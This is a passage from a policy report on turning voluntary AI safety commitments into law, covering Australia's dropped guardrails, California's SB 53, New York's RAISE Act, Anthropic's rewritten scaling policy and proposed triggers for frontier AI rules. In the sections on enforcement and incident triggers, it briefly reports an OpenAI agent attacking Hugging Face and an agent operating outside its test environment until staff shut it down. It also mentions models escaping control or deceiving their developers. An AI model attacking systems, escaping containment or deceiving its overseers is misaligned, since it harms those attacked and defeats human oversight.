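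Support for the compulsory guardrails then faded. Ed Husic, the minister who had proposed them, lost his post after the May 2025 election, although his party won. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the proposal until officials had reviewed the gaps in existing law. In October the government replaced the ten voluntary guardrails with shorter guidance on six practices. In December its National AI Plan dropped the compulsory guardrails and relied instead on existing laws and a new AI safety institute.

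Australian companies that waited were therefore proved right. A business that spent money on the ten guardrails in 2024 may have gained safer systems, but it got no head start on complying with a law. Like the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules, this gives companies a reason to take the next announcement less seriously.

### What the announcements were worth

A promised law puts less pressure on firms as its chance of passing falls. In the earlier invented example, when that chance drops from 50% to 10%, the highest protection level the firm will accept falls from 7.9 to 3.5. By early 2025 the chance of federal AI legislation had dropped sharply in both the United States and Canada, and neither government had made any binding commitment that would have kept it high.

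The American announcement may have had some effect while it lasted. The leading companies met between two-thirds and five-sixths of the indicators at the end of 2024, when Biden's order was still in force. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that some have since retreated from their safety promises, which would fit a weaker threat of regulation. Fiercer competition between the companies could explain the retreat just as well, and Wang and colleagues' scores end too early to help decide between the two explanations.

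Canada's government had a bill, penalties and a rough timetable for its planned law, but the law never passed. Companies there faced a bill that would lapse if the parliamentary session ended before it passed. Norway's boardroom quota survived a change of government because Parliament had passed it before the waiting period began.

The same party stayed in office in Britain and Australia, so a change of government can't explain why their promised laws weren't passed. British ministers postponed theirs and Australian ministers abandoned theirs, and neither needed a vote to do so. Britain got some value from its voluntary arrangement because its institute gained access to unreleased models, though companies may have granted it mostly because they wanted the institute's expert help and good relations with the government. Australia's announcement seems to have been the least useful, since the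 government gave companies a detailed text to prepare for and then withdrew it.

None of the four countries passed the law it had promised, so we can't tell whether the pledges would have weakened it. There is also little evidence on delay, except from Australia, where businesses that took no action for 15 months were no worse off.

Governments that already had legal powers achieved more. Australia's online safety regulator wrote a binding standard for some generative AI services while the guardrails were still under discussion, and it took effect in December 2024. Companies could read the draft, object to it and see the final rules before they had to comply. The US Commerce Department used powers that Congress had granted for another purpose to take two Anthropic models off the market. The models were gone within days of the government's decision, and outsiders still don't know what a developer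 must do to avoid the same treatment.

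## State laws that bind AI companies to their own safety frameworks

Congress never passed the law that the Biden administration promised alongside the 2023 White House commitments, but three states have since passed laws making AI companies' own safety frameworks binding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI.

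No earlier conversion clause provided for these laws. Companies had been publishing frameworks voluntarily since 2023, and California's legislature noted in the Act that the practice was already common but that some developers disclosed too little. When Britain made its device code law, it chose three of the 13 guidelines. California's Act instead requires each company to follow the rules it writes for itself.

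### What California and New York require

Both laws cover "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must explain in their frameworks how they manage "catastrophic risk". This means the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

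The details below come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the Californian text, and from the New York State Senate's text of the 2026 amendments.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes the company's approach to ten topics, such as danger thresholds, outside assessment and the security of model weights | Describes "in detail" how the company handles the same ten |
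| Reports on each new model | Summary of risk assessments, results and the role of outside evaluators | The same |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Summary to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
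| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Updating the rules | A state department recommends new definitions to the legislature each year | A new office can write regulations, including extra reporting duties |

In either state, only the attorney general can sue a company for violating its own framework. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years and to pay the new office's costs.

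### How a company's own words become enforceable

Under SB 53 the conversion works like this:

1. The company decides which document is its framework and what to promise in it. The Act lists the topics but sets no level of safety.
2. The company publishes the framework on its website. No official has to approve it.
3. The company must then "comply with" what it published, so breaking a promise in the framework also breaks the law.
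4. The attorney general can sue, and the penalty depends on how serious the violation was.
5. If the company makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The new text then becomes the rule.

Suppose a developer's framework says that outside experts will test every model before release. If the developer skips the test, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million. But it could first change the sentence to say that experts will test a model "where appropriate" and publish the change. It would have to give a reason, such as a shortage of good testers, but the reason wouldn't have to convince anyone. Skipping the test would then probably be legal.

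The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban covers everything a company says on the subject, so a developer that promoted a voluntary safety policy while ignoring it could be liable even if the policy were not its official framework.

A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue, although penalties for several violations would add up. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be at least €15 million.

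### Were the laws weaker than they could have been?

Stricter bills came close to becoming law in both states. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and asked a group of experts for recommendations, which SB 53 followed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor".

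SB 53 lost provisions before it passed. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. Winshell's later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), describes late amendments that narrowed who is protected. The final text protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer outside that group who notices a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

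New York's retreat is easier to measure because the legislature passed a strict version first. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the law into line with California's.

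Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The start date moved from 90 days after signing to January 2027, a delay of about nine months. The version the legislature first passed also barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law does not. Earlier drafts had also included outside audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

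The laws also require little that the leading companies weren't already doing. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many of its competitors already followed. The EU's code goes further on outside testing, where SB 53 only requires a company to describe its approach.

Some of SB 53's duties were new for most companies. The law requires every large developer to send California summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and few companies had previously agreed to give the federal government non-public information about their models.

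Supporters can also reply that SB 53 was never meant to set a safety level. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on how to implement the law, describes its purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for later policies. AEI similarly considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Since the governor had vetoed SB 1047, the realistic alternative in California may have been no law. That argument is weaker in New York, where the legislature had already passed the stricter bill and Hochul agreed to sign it only with changes.

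### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set capability levels and the protections each would require, and the company said it would delay training or release if the protections weren't ready. On 24 February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, go through the changes:

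- The company dropped the commitment to pause if it could not keep risks at an acceptable level.
- Protection against theft by state-level hackers became a recommendation for the whole industry and no longer a promise by Anthropic.
- Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse stayed in place.
- Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some unreleased models as well as public ones.
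- It also began publishing a list of safety goals, which are not binding.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. Its tests had proved ambiguous, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some protections planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic also argued in the new policy that if it slowed down while its competitors did not, less careful developers would take the lead.

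Critics doubted that Anthropic's old promise had been as conditional as the company now suggested. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". A LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that an earlier statement about delaying "if needed" would be an odd way to say "unless others don't delay".

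From its second version, the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote that let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund blamed the company for not correcting the impression that its promise was firm. They also worried that other developers would copy the retreat but not the new reports. Their overall view was still fairly positive, because they thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not have kept.

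SB 53 did not prevent any of this. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework as its legal document and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. The pause commitment was in the voluntary policy, so the attorney general could not enforce it. Even if it had been in the legal document, SB 53 would only have required Anthropic to publish the new version with a justification, which it did on the day of the change.

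Anthropic had written in December that the law would ensure companies couldn't abandon their commitments "quietly". This rewrite was public, but the announcement did not cover everything that had changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found 86 material changes in version 3.0, of which the company's account omitted 27 and identified another 31 only vaguely.

Later versions restored a little. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and gave the trust that oversees the company the power to approve outside reviewers, according to the version history on Anthropic's website.

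### Does liability make companies promise less?

A company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones. The law also treats careful companies more harshly than careless ones, because the developer with the most specific promises has the most ways to break the law. Bengio and colleagues report that frameworks differ in how often companies test, how they define thresholds and whether they promise to pause or even delete a dangerous model.

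A company tempted to drop a safeguard before a launch must now either break state law or publicly explain the change. A legal duty can also cover companies that would otherwise publish no safety framework.

The best evidence so far comes from Zhu, who compared 12 pairs of consecutive frameworks from seven developers, classified how each commitment had changed, and checked whether the company's own account disclosed the change. Of the existing commitments that changed materially, companies weakened, removed or moved 75%. They clearly announced 30% of those weakenings, compared with 48% of the strengthenings.

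The trend predates the law, which does not seem to have stopped it. In revisions before 1 January 2026, 78% of changes weakened a commitment, compared with 72% afterwards. Companies failed to announce 60% of changes clearly before that date and 67% afterwards. There were too few revisions in either period for these differences to mean much. Claude models also did most of the coding, and nobody else independently checked Zhu's decisions by hand.

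The table covers five revisions from 2026, all by American companies.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Anthropic, February | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind, April | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, April | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, June | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Across all 12 pairs, new and strengthened commitments slightly outnumber weakened ones, but this count weights every change equally. Meta added 57 commitments and also changed its rule for models that reach its high-risk threshold from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations", which probably matters more than most of the additions.

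A few changes suggest that companies are lowering their promises toward the legal minimum. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It now promises to do so at least every twelve, and its list of changes explains this as alignment "with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU code both call for a yearly review. Anthropic moved its plans for security audits from its voluntary policy to its compliance framework, which made them enforceable but less specific. xAI replaced a numerical limit on how often its model could be dishonest in a test with a general statement about acceptable risk.

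There is less evidence that the law has led companies without a framework to publish one. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI issued a new framework on 30 December, two days before the law took effect. The deadline clearly mattered to both. But in September 2026 Zhu counted 12 developers that had published a framework, the same number METR counted in March 2025. Many of the companies without one may be too small for the law to cover.

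OpenAI has also published a separate governance framework alongside its main one. Putting voluntary and legally binding commitments in different documents could be a reasonable compromise. A company can keep an ambitious voluntary policy without fearing a lawsuit each time it falls short, while the state enforces a more modest text. But the promises people care about most may stay in the document with no legal force.

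The binding text isn't very stable either. Anthropic revised its compliance framework three times in the framework's first seven months, twice partly to match changes in its voluntary policy. It also took the earlier versions off the site that hosted them, so outsiders can't check its published list of changes. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. A marked-up copy of each revision would meet most of that requirement. Anthropic already publishes one for most revisions of its voluntary policy, though not for version 3.0.

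### Enforcement so far

There is no public sign yet of a lawsuit or penalty under SB 53, and New York's law has not taken effect. One possible test is xAI's June 2026 revision of its safety framework, for which Zhu found no published explanation. If SB 53 covers xAI and the changes were material, the company had to publish a justification by the end of July. But SB 53 doesn't define "material modification", and Zhu may have missed an explanation.

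The first major incidents fell outside the reporting rules. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, considers the narrower law a mistake. Under SB 53, a model's escape from control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, causes harm on the scale of a catastrophe, or involves deceiving the developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's amended law uses the same definition, so its 72-hour deadline would not have applied either. Ziosi and colleagues list the reporting of serious incidents among the gaps that California still has to fill.

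From January 2027, California must summarise incidents every year, but only in anonymous form, so the public will learn little about individual companies from the state's reports. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, already wants more power. He and a state senator introduced a bill to impose stronger guardrails and "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

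### Attempts to override the states

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump tried again to block such laws with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). An executive order can't override a state law on its own. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, and Congress has not passed such an act.

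Newsom justified SB 53 partly by the lack of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Act does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard, which can be nonbinding guidance, is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard and then fails to do so violates California law, so a voluntary federal document could become binding in California without any action by Congress.

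Anthropic wants a federal law that would make the same transparency practices mandatory. It would cover developers that state laws do not, and companies would have one set of rules. If it also overrode state laws, New York's new office would lose its power to add reporting duties, and the minimum requirements would stay at the level companies' own frameworks had set until Congress acted again.

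## Triggers proposed for frontier AI, compared with the earlier cases

The earlier cases took anywhere from 180 days to more than six years to produce a binding rule, and some never produced one.

| Case | Trigger | Who decided | Did it take effect? | Time from condition to binding rule | Binding rule compared with the voluntary one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, boardroom quota | Too few companies complying in July 2005 | Ministers | Yes | 6 months, then 2 years to comply | Same 40% target |
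| Germany, bottle deposit | Refillables below 72% of the market in two surveys | Government, by publishing the second result | Yes | 5 years | A deposit instead of a market share |
| US, light bulbs | No adequate federal standard by January 2017 | Energy Department | Yes, late | 6½ years to full enforcement (3 planned) | No voluntary code |
| US, vibration service bulbs | Sales above twice the forecast | Energy Department, using industry figures | Yes | About 2 years | No voluntary code |
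| EU, car emissions | None, only a promise to propose a law | Commission, then ministers and Parliament | A law passed | 7 years from the missed target to full effect | 130 g instead of 140 g |
| US, automatic braking | None | Congress and the safety regulator | Rule issued, not yet in force | Almost 8 years from Congress's order | Much stricter |
| Britain, connected devices | Market not improving "quickly" | Ministers, then Parliament | Yes | 6 years from the warning | Parts of 3 guidelines out of 13 |
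| US, toys | New version of the industry standard | Nobody, unless the regulator objects | Yes | 180 days | Nearly identical |
| Australia, online safety | Draft code inadequate | Regulator | Yes, for two of the first eight codes | About 19 months | Stricter than the refused drafts |
| EU, general-purpose AI code | No adequate code by August 2025 | Commission | No, the code was ready | None | The code stays voluntary |
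| US, Canada, Britain and Australia, AI pledges | None | Governments | No promised law passed | None | None |
| California, AI safety frameworks | None | Legislature | Yes | No condition | The companies' own text, which they can rewrite |

The two fastest rules, on toys and boardrooms, already had a finished text. The German deposit and the American light bulb ban did too, but officials first had to publish a result or acknowledge a failure, and both rules took at least five years. Any trigger for AI therefore needs checking on four points: whether anyone can deny that the condition has occurred, who measures it, whether a single firm's effort makes a difference, and whether officials can update the rule.

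### A fixed date

A date is the simplest trigger, and governments already use it for AI. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The accord that six companies signed in September was only "morally binding", so it is unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline.

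A fixed date requires no measurement, and nobody can dispute that it has arrived. But a date alone gives firms a reason to wait, and a legislature can move it, as the EU did with its high-risk AI rules.

### A dangerous capability found in testing

Holden Karnofsky set out the best-known capability trigger in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. Under an "if-then commitment", a developer whose model has a certain dangerous capability must have certain protections in place or delay release or further development.

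Karnofsky's main example of a "tripwire" is a model that could advise a malicious person on chemical or biological weapons well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging one. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A developer whose model crosses this tripwire may release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

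This trigger applies to each developer separately. A German bottler had almost no control over whether the national refillable share stayed above 72%, but an AI developer's extra duties depend on its own model. Karnofsky also points out that people who disagree about the pace of AI can accept the same commitment. Those who doubt that the capability will ever arrive expect the commitment to require little more than the tests.

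The tests are the weak point of these triggers. The ideal experiment would ask novices to make a weapon with a model's help and compare them with a control group. Nobody could run that safely, so most developers used quick question-and-answer tests when Karnofsky wrote. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that such tests are much better at ruling out danger than at establishing it. A model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't help a novice, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous. A developer with a high-scoring model can therefore always argue that the score proves little. Anthropic gave ambiguous tests as a reason for rewriting its policy in 2026.

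One possible remedy is Righetti's proposal for tests that would persuade a sceptical policymaker, such as a randomised trial with non-experts. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose another, which would make developers provide evidence that a model is safe and keep it unreleased if the result is ambiguous. This second approach would settle most disputes in the public's favour, but it would also hold back some harmless models.

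Computing power is much easier to measure. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which any model trained with more than a set amount would need close oversight, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause its development. A developer would find it hard to deny how much computing it had used, just as bulb makers could not easily deny their own sales. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the first threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less computing, so some researchers want to revise the threshold every year or even every couple of months.

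Karnofsky expected companies to adopt if-then commitments first, then auditors and standards bodies to refine them, with regulation possible from about 2026. California and New York have introduced partial regulation, which requires each developer to follow its own framework but doesn't specify which capabilities should trigger which protections.

### An incident, or too few companies complying

Bills in Congress already use incidents to trigger duties on the company concerned, but not new rules for the whole industry. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, lists four kinds of critical incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially greater risk. Only one requires harm. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum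 LessWrong, gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours.

This definition would probably have covered the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, which California's law did not. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that it never lost control of an agent that was outside its test environment for an hour before staff shut it down.

An incident trigger that made the rules binding on everyone would have a worse flaw, because one careless developer could subject even careful developers to the rules, and each would have a reason to hide its own incidents. Such a trigger would therefore have to rely on reports from victims and outside investigators as well as from developers.

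Nobody in the current AI debate seems to advocate Norway's test, the share of companies complying. Wildeford's account of how voluntary norms become law comes closest. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, treats gaps in coverage as a reason to legislate at once. He wants independent monitors inside AI companies and argues that only a law can require them of every company.

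Because there are so few frontier developers, each would affect the compliance rate more than a bottler with 1% of the market. If one of the six companies in the September accord ignored it, compliance would fall to 83%. That company might be the most reckless developer, and a 90% test would count the accord as a failure even though the other five complied. Compliance is also hard to measure, as the scoring of the White House commitments showed.

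### Rules that wait until compliance is cheap

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that a legislature could pass a safety rule now with an "automatability trigger", so that it starts only when AI can cheaply do most of the work of following it. That work includes running tests, monitoring for incidents and writing reports. The paper's two authors, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulation, expect AI systems to take over much of it. A podcast from Lawfare, a publication on national security law, compares the idea to sunrise clauses, which delay a rule's start.

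The paper's example is a bill that would fine anyone who exports, without permission, the weights of a model that greatly helps novices engineer a pathogen. The bill would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce, in their "reasonable discretion", determined that an automated system could identify the models it covers. The system would have to:

- wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones;
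- cost no more than $10,000 per test and be available to every firm on fair terms;
- explain its result clearly enough for people to review it.

The figures are placeholders. Unlike a size threshold, which puts the cost on rich companies, this trigger would cap the cost for every firm. It would also give software developers reason to expect a market for compliance tools. The trigger wouldn't help with duties that AI can't speed up, such as guarding a data centre or waiting six months before publishing a model's weights.

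The 1% limits would be very hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, officials would need to test it on about 300 models already known to be dangerous and see no misses. Far fewer exist, and according to the paper, assessing even one now relies heavily on human experts. A Secretary who disliked the rule could reasonably say for years that the evidence was insufficient.

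The companies best able to build the tool may be the ones the rule would bind, so they could postpone the rule by not building it. The paper acknowledges that the rule might start too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before compliance becomes cheap. The EU's abandoned plan for its high-risk rules would have partly addressed the risk of delay by setting a fixed final date.

| Trigger | Can anyone dispute the condition? | Who measures it? | Does one firm's effort count? | Can officials update the rule? |
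|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | No | Nobody needs to | No | Only if the law gives them that power |
| Dangerous capability | Yes, unless the developer has to prove safety | Mostly the developer | Yes | Yes, but companies can also lower their own thresholds |
| Computing power | Hardly | Developer, with outside checks possible | Yes | Yes, and they must do so often |
| Serious incident | Yes, on cause and seriousness | Developer, victims | Only to cause it | Usually after the harm |
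| Too few companies | Yes, on what counts as complying | Regulator or auditor | Somewhat | Only if the law gives them that power |
| Cheap compliance | Yes, on error rates | Commerce Secretary | Only by building the tool | Partly, as the tools improve |

### The bills in Congress

Three bills on frontier AI were under consideration in early December 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

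| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In committee since 23 July, later revised | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Distinctive feature | Companies write frameworks, and outsiders audit them | Government approval before release | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Lead time | 180 days for the regulator's rules, one year for companies' frameworks and audits (July text) | | 18 months for most measures |

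The July version of the FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act would allow civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs.

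FRONTIER and SAFE AI would count their deadlines from the day the president signs them, without waiting for a voluntary code to fail. If FRONTIER became law on 1 January 2027, large developers would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor by January 2028, even if the regulator's rules, due by the end of June 2027, were late. This avoids the problem that delayed the EU's high-risk rules.

The July text is weaker on updating. The regulator must review its requirements for frameworks every year, but it can only raise the thresholds that determine which models and companies the law covers. The threshold for models is 10²⁶ operations. As algorithms improve, developers will be able to train equally dangerous models with less computing, and the regulator couldn't lower the threshold to keep them covered. Scholefield and colleagues' review suggests a need to lower thresholds instead.

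Two other proposals come closer to the wording of a conversion or sunset clause. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would create a federal testing programme to give Congress evidence for later rules. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis by a research group worried about AI causing extinction, reports that Congress would have to receive a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight within 360 days. The deadline applies to the recommendation, which legislators could then ignore, as with the European Commission's promise on car emissions.

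The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft from which FRONTIER's main provisions came, would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. After that, the states could have acted again unless Congress extended the ban, so in this case the sunset would have favoured regulation.

### A sample clause and how to evade it

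Suppose a country has a voluntary code on testing models before release, starting in January 2027. A drafter in a hurry might write:

> If the Minister determines after 1 January 2028 that fewer than nine in ten signatories test new models before release, the Minister shall by order make the Code binding on signatories.

It looks firm, but almost every phrase offers a way out.

| Words | How someone could evade them | Repair |
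|---|---|---|
| "If the Minister determines" | A hostile minister never makes a finding | Start the duty on a date, with no finding |
| "fewer than nine in ten" | A reckless developer hides behind nine careful ones | Judge each developer separately |
| "signatories" | A company leaves the code | Cover every frontier developer |
| "test" | A company picks a test that it knows its model will pass | Use an outside evaluator and a common manual |
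| "new models" | A company calls its new model an update | Include substantial modifications |
| "before release" | A company uses the model internally for months | Cover any use outside a sealed test environment |
| "shall by order" | The order comes late, or lawyers dispute whether the duty exists without it | Put the prohibition in the Act |
| "make the Code binding" | Companies wait, because the later rule costs no more than the code | Make the fallback rule more costly for firms that ignored the code |

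A repaired version might read:

1. From 1 January 2028, no developer may release a frontier model or a substantially modified one, or use it outside a sealed test environment, until the national laboratory has tested it.
2. A developer is exempt for a year if a licensed auditor, chosen by the regulator, has published a finding that it followed the Code throughout the previous year.
3. If the laboratory does not report within 60 days, a licensed evaluator may test the model instead.
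4. A new version of the Code's testing manual takes effect 180 days after the standards body publishes it, unless the regulator finds in writing that it would weaken testing.
5. The regulator or any regional attorney general may ask a court to enforce paragraph 1.

The exemption gives each company its own reason to follow the code during 2027, before anything is binding. Suppose following the code costs $20 million a year and a company plans three releases in 2028. Ignoring the code saves the $20 million but could delay each release by up to 60 days, or 180 days in all. At that maximum, ignoring the code saves money only if each day of delay costs the company less than about $111,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which the state laws impose their heaviest duties, earns about $1.4 million a day. Delaying a new model wouldn't cost it all of that, because it would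 still be selling older models, but losing a tenth would make following the code cheaper.

Paragraph 3 protects against an official who denies the laboratory the staff it needs or uses the laboratory to delay a company the government dislikes. Paragraph 4 draws on the American toy law, and paragraph 5 on California's role in the light bulb dispute.

The repairs leave gaps. Few organisations can test frontier models, so the regulator might have no competent auditors to choose from. FRONTIER's July text has useful rules for this. Its licensed verifiers must show independence from the industry, and they can lose their licence if models they approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem.

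Companies may also become much better at finding loopholes. *Can we rely on law*, another LessWrong post, reports impressive results from a fairly small open model and expects the cost of finding loopholes to fall quickly. Drafters could add a general rule, like those in many countries' tax laws, that lets courts disregard arrangements made mainly to avoid the clause, but this would make the law less predictable for honest companies. A later legislature could also postpone the date, however the clause is worded.

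### The case against any such clause

The most serious objection is that a government able to pass a conversion clause could pass the binding rule instead. Both need a majority now, and the clause gives opponents extra time to undo it. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups urged the Senate to have the government, not the companies, set mandatory safety standards and require independent audits. They argued that voluntary commitments reach only as far as technology companies allow. Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments, agrees that governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves.

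Supporters of a clause can answer that legislators sometimes accept a distant rule when they would reject an immediate one. In 2007, Congress passed the light bulb fallback, which was to take effect in 2020. But Schiff notes that the biggest AI companies are now "clamoring for regulation", so a delay may win little support. The supporters' argument is weakest for incident reporting and outside audits, where legislators already know roughly what to require. It is stronger for testing, because methods change so quickly that a manual written into law today could soon be useless.

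The opposite objection is that governments should not promise a mandate at all. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favours light regulation, argues that a government should intervene only to correct a demonstrated market failure, and only when the benefits exceed the costs. Waiting lets officials learn more before they commit, and a conversion clause gives up some of that advantage by fixing the rule in advance. The group wants any rules to include sunset provisions and periodic reviews.

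The American braking rule supports this argument, since the regulator is still asking carmakers whether the standard is practicable. But waiting only helps if someone collects the evidence. AI developers hold most of it, and the groups that wrote to the Senate complain that neither lawmakers nor the public have meaningful insight into what the models can do. Requiring disclosure during the waiting period would fit the economic argument better.

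A weak clause could also prevent a stronger law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft federal bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers could do this while the political opportunity for stronger regulation is open. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because it would have overridden so many state laws. A conversion clause could likewise block stronger rules if legislators take it to mean that the matter is settled until 2028. Leaving states free to go further, as the three current bills do, reduces this danger because states could exceed a weak federal rule in the meantime.
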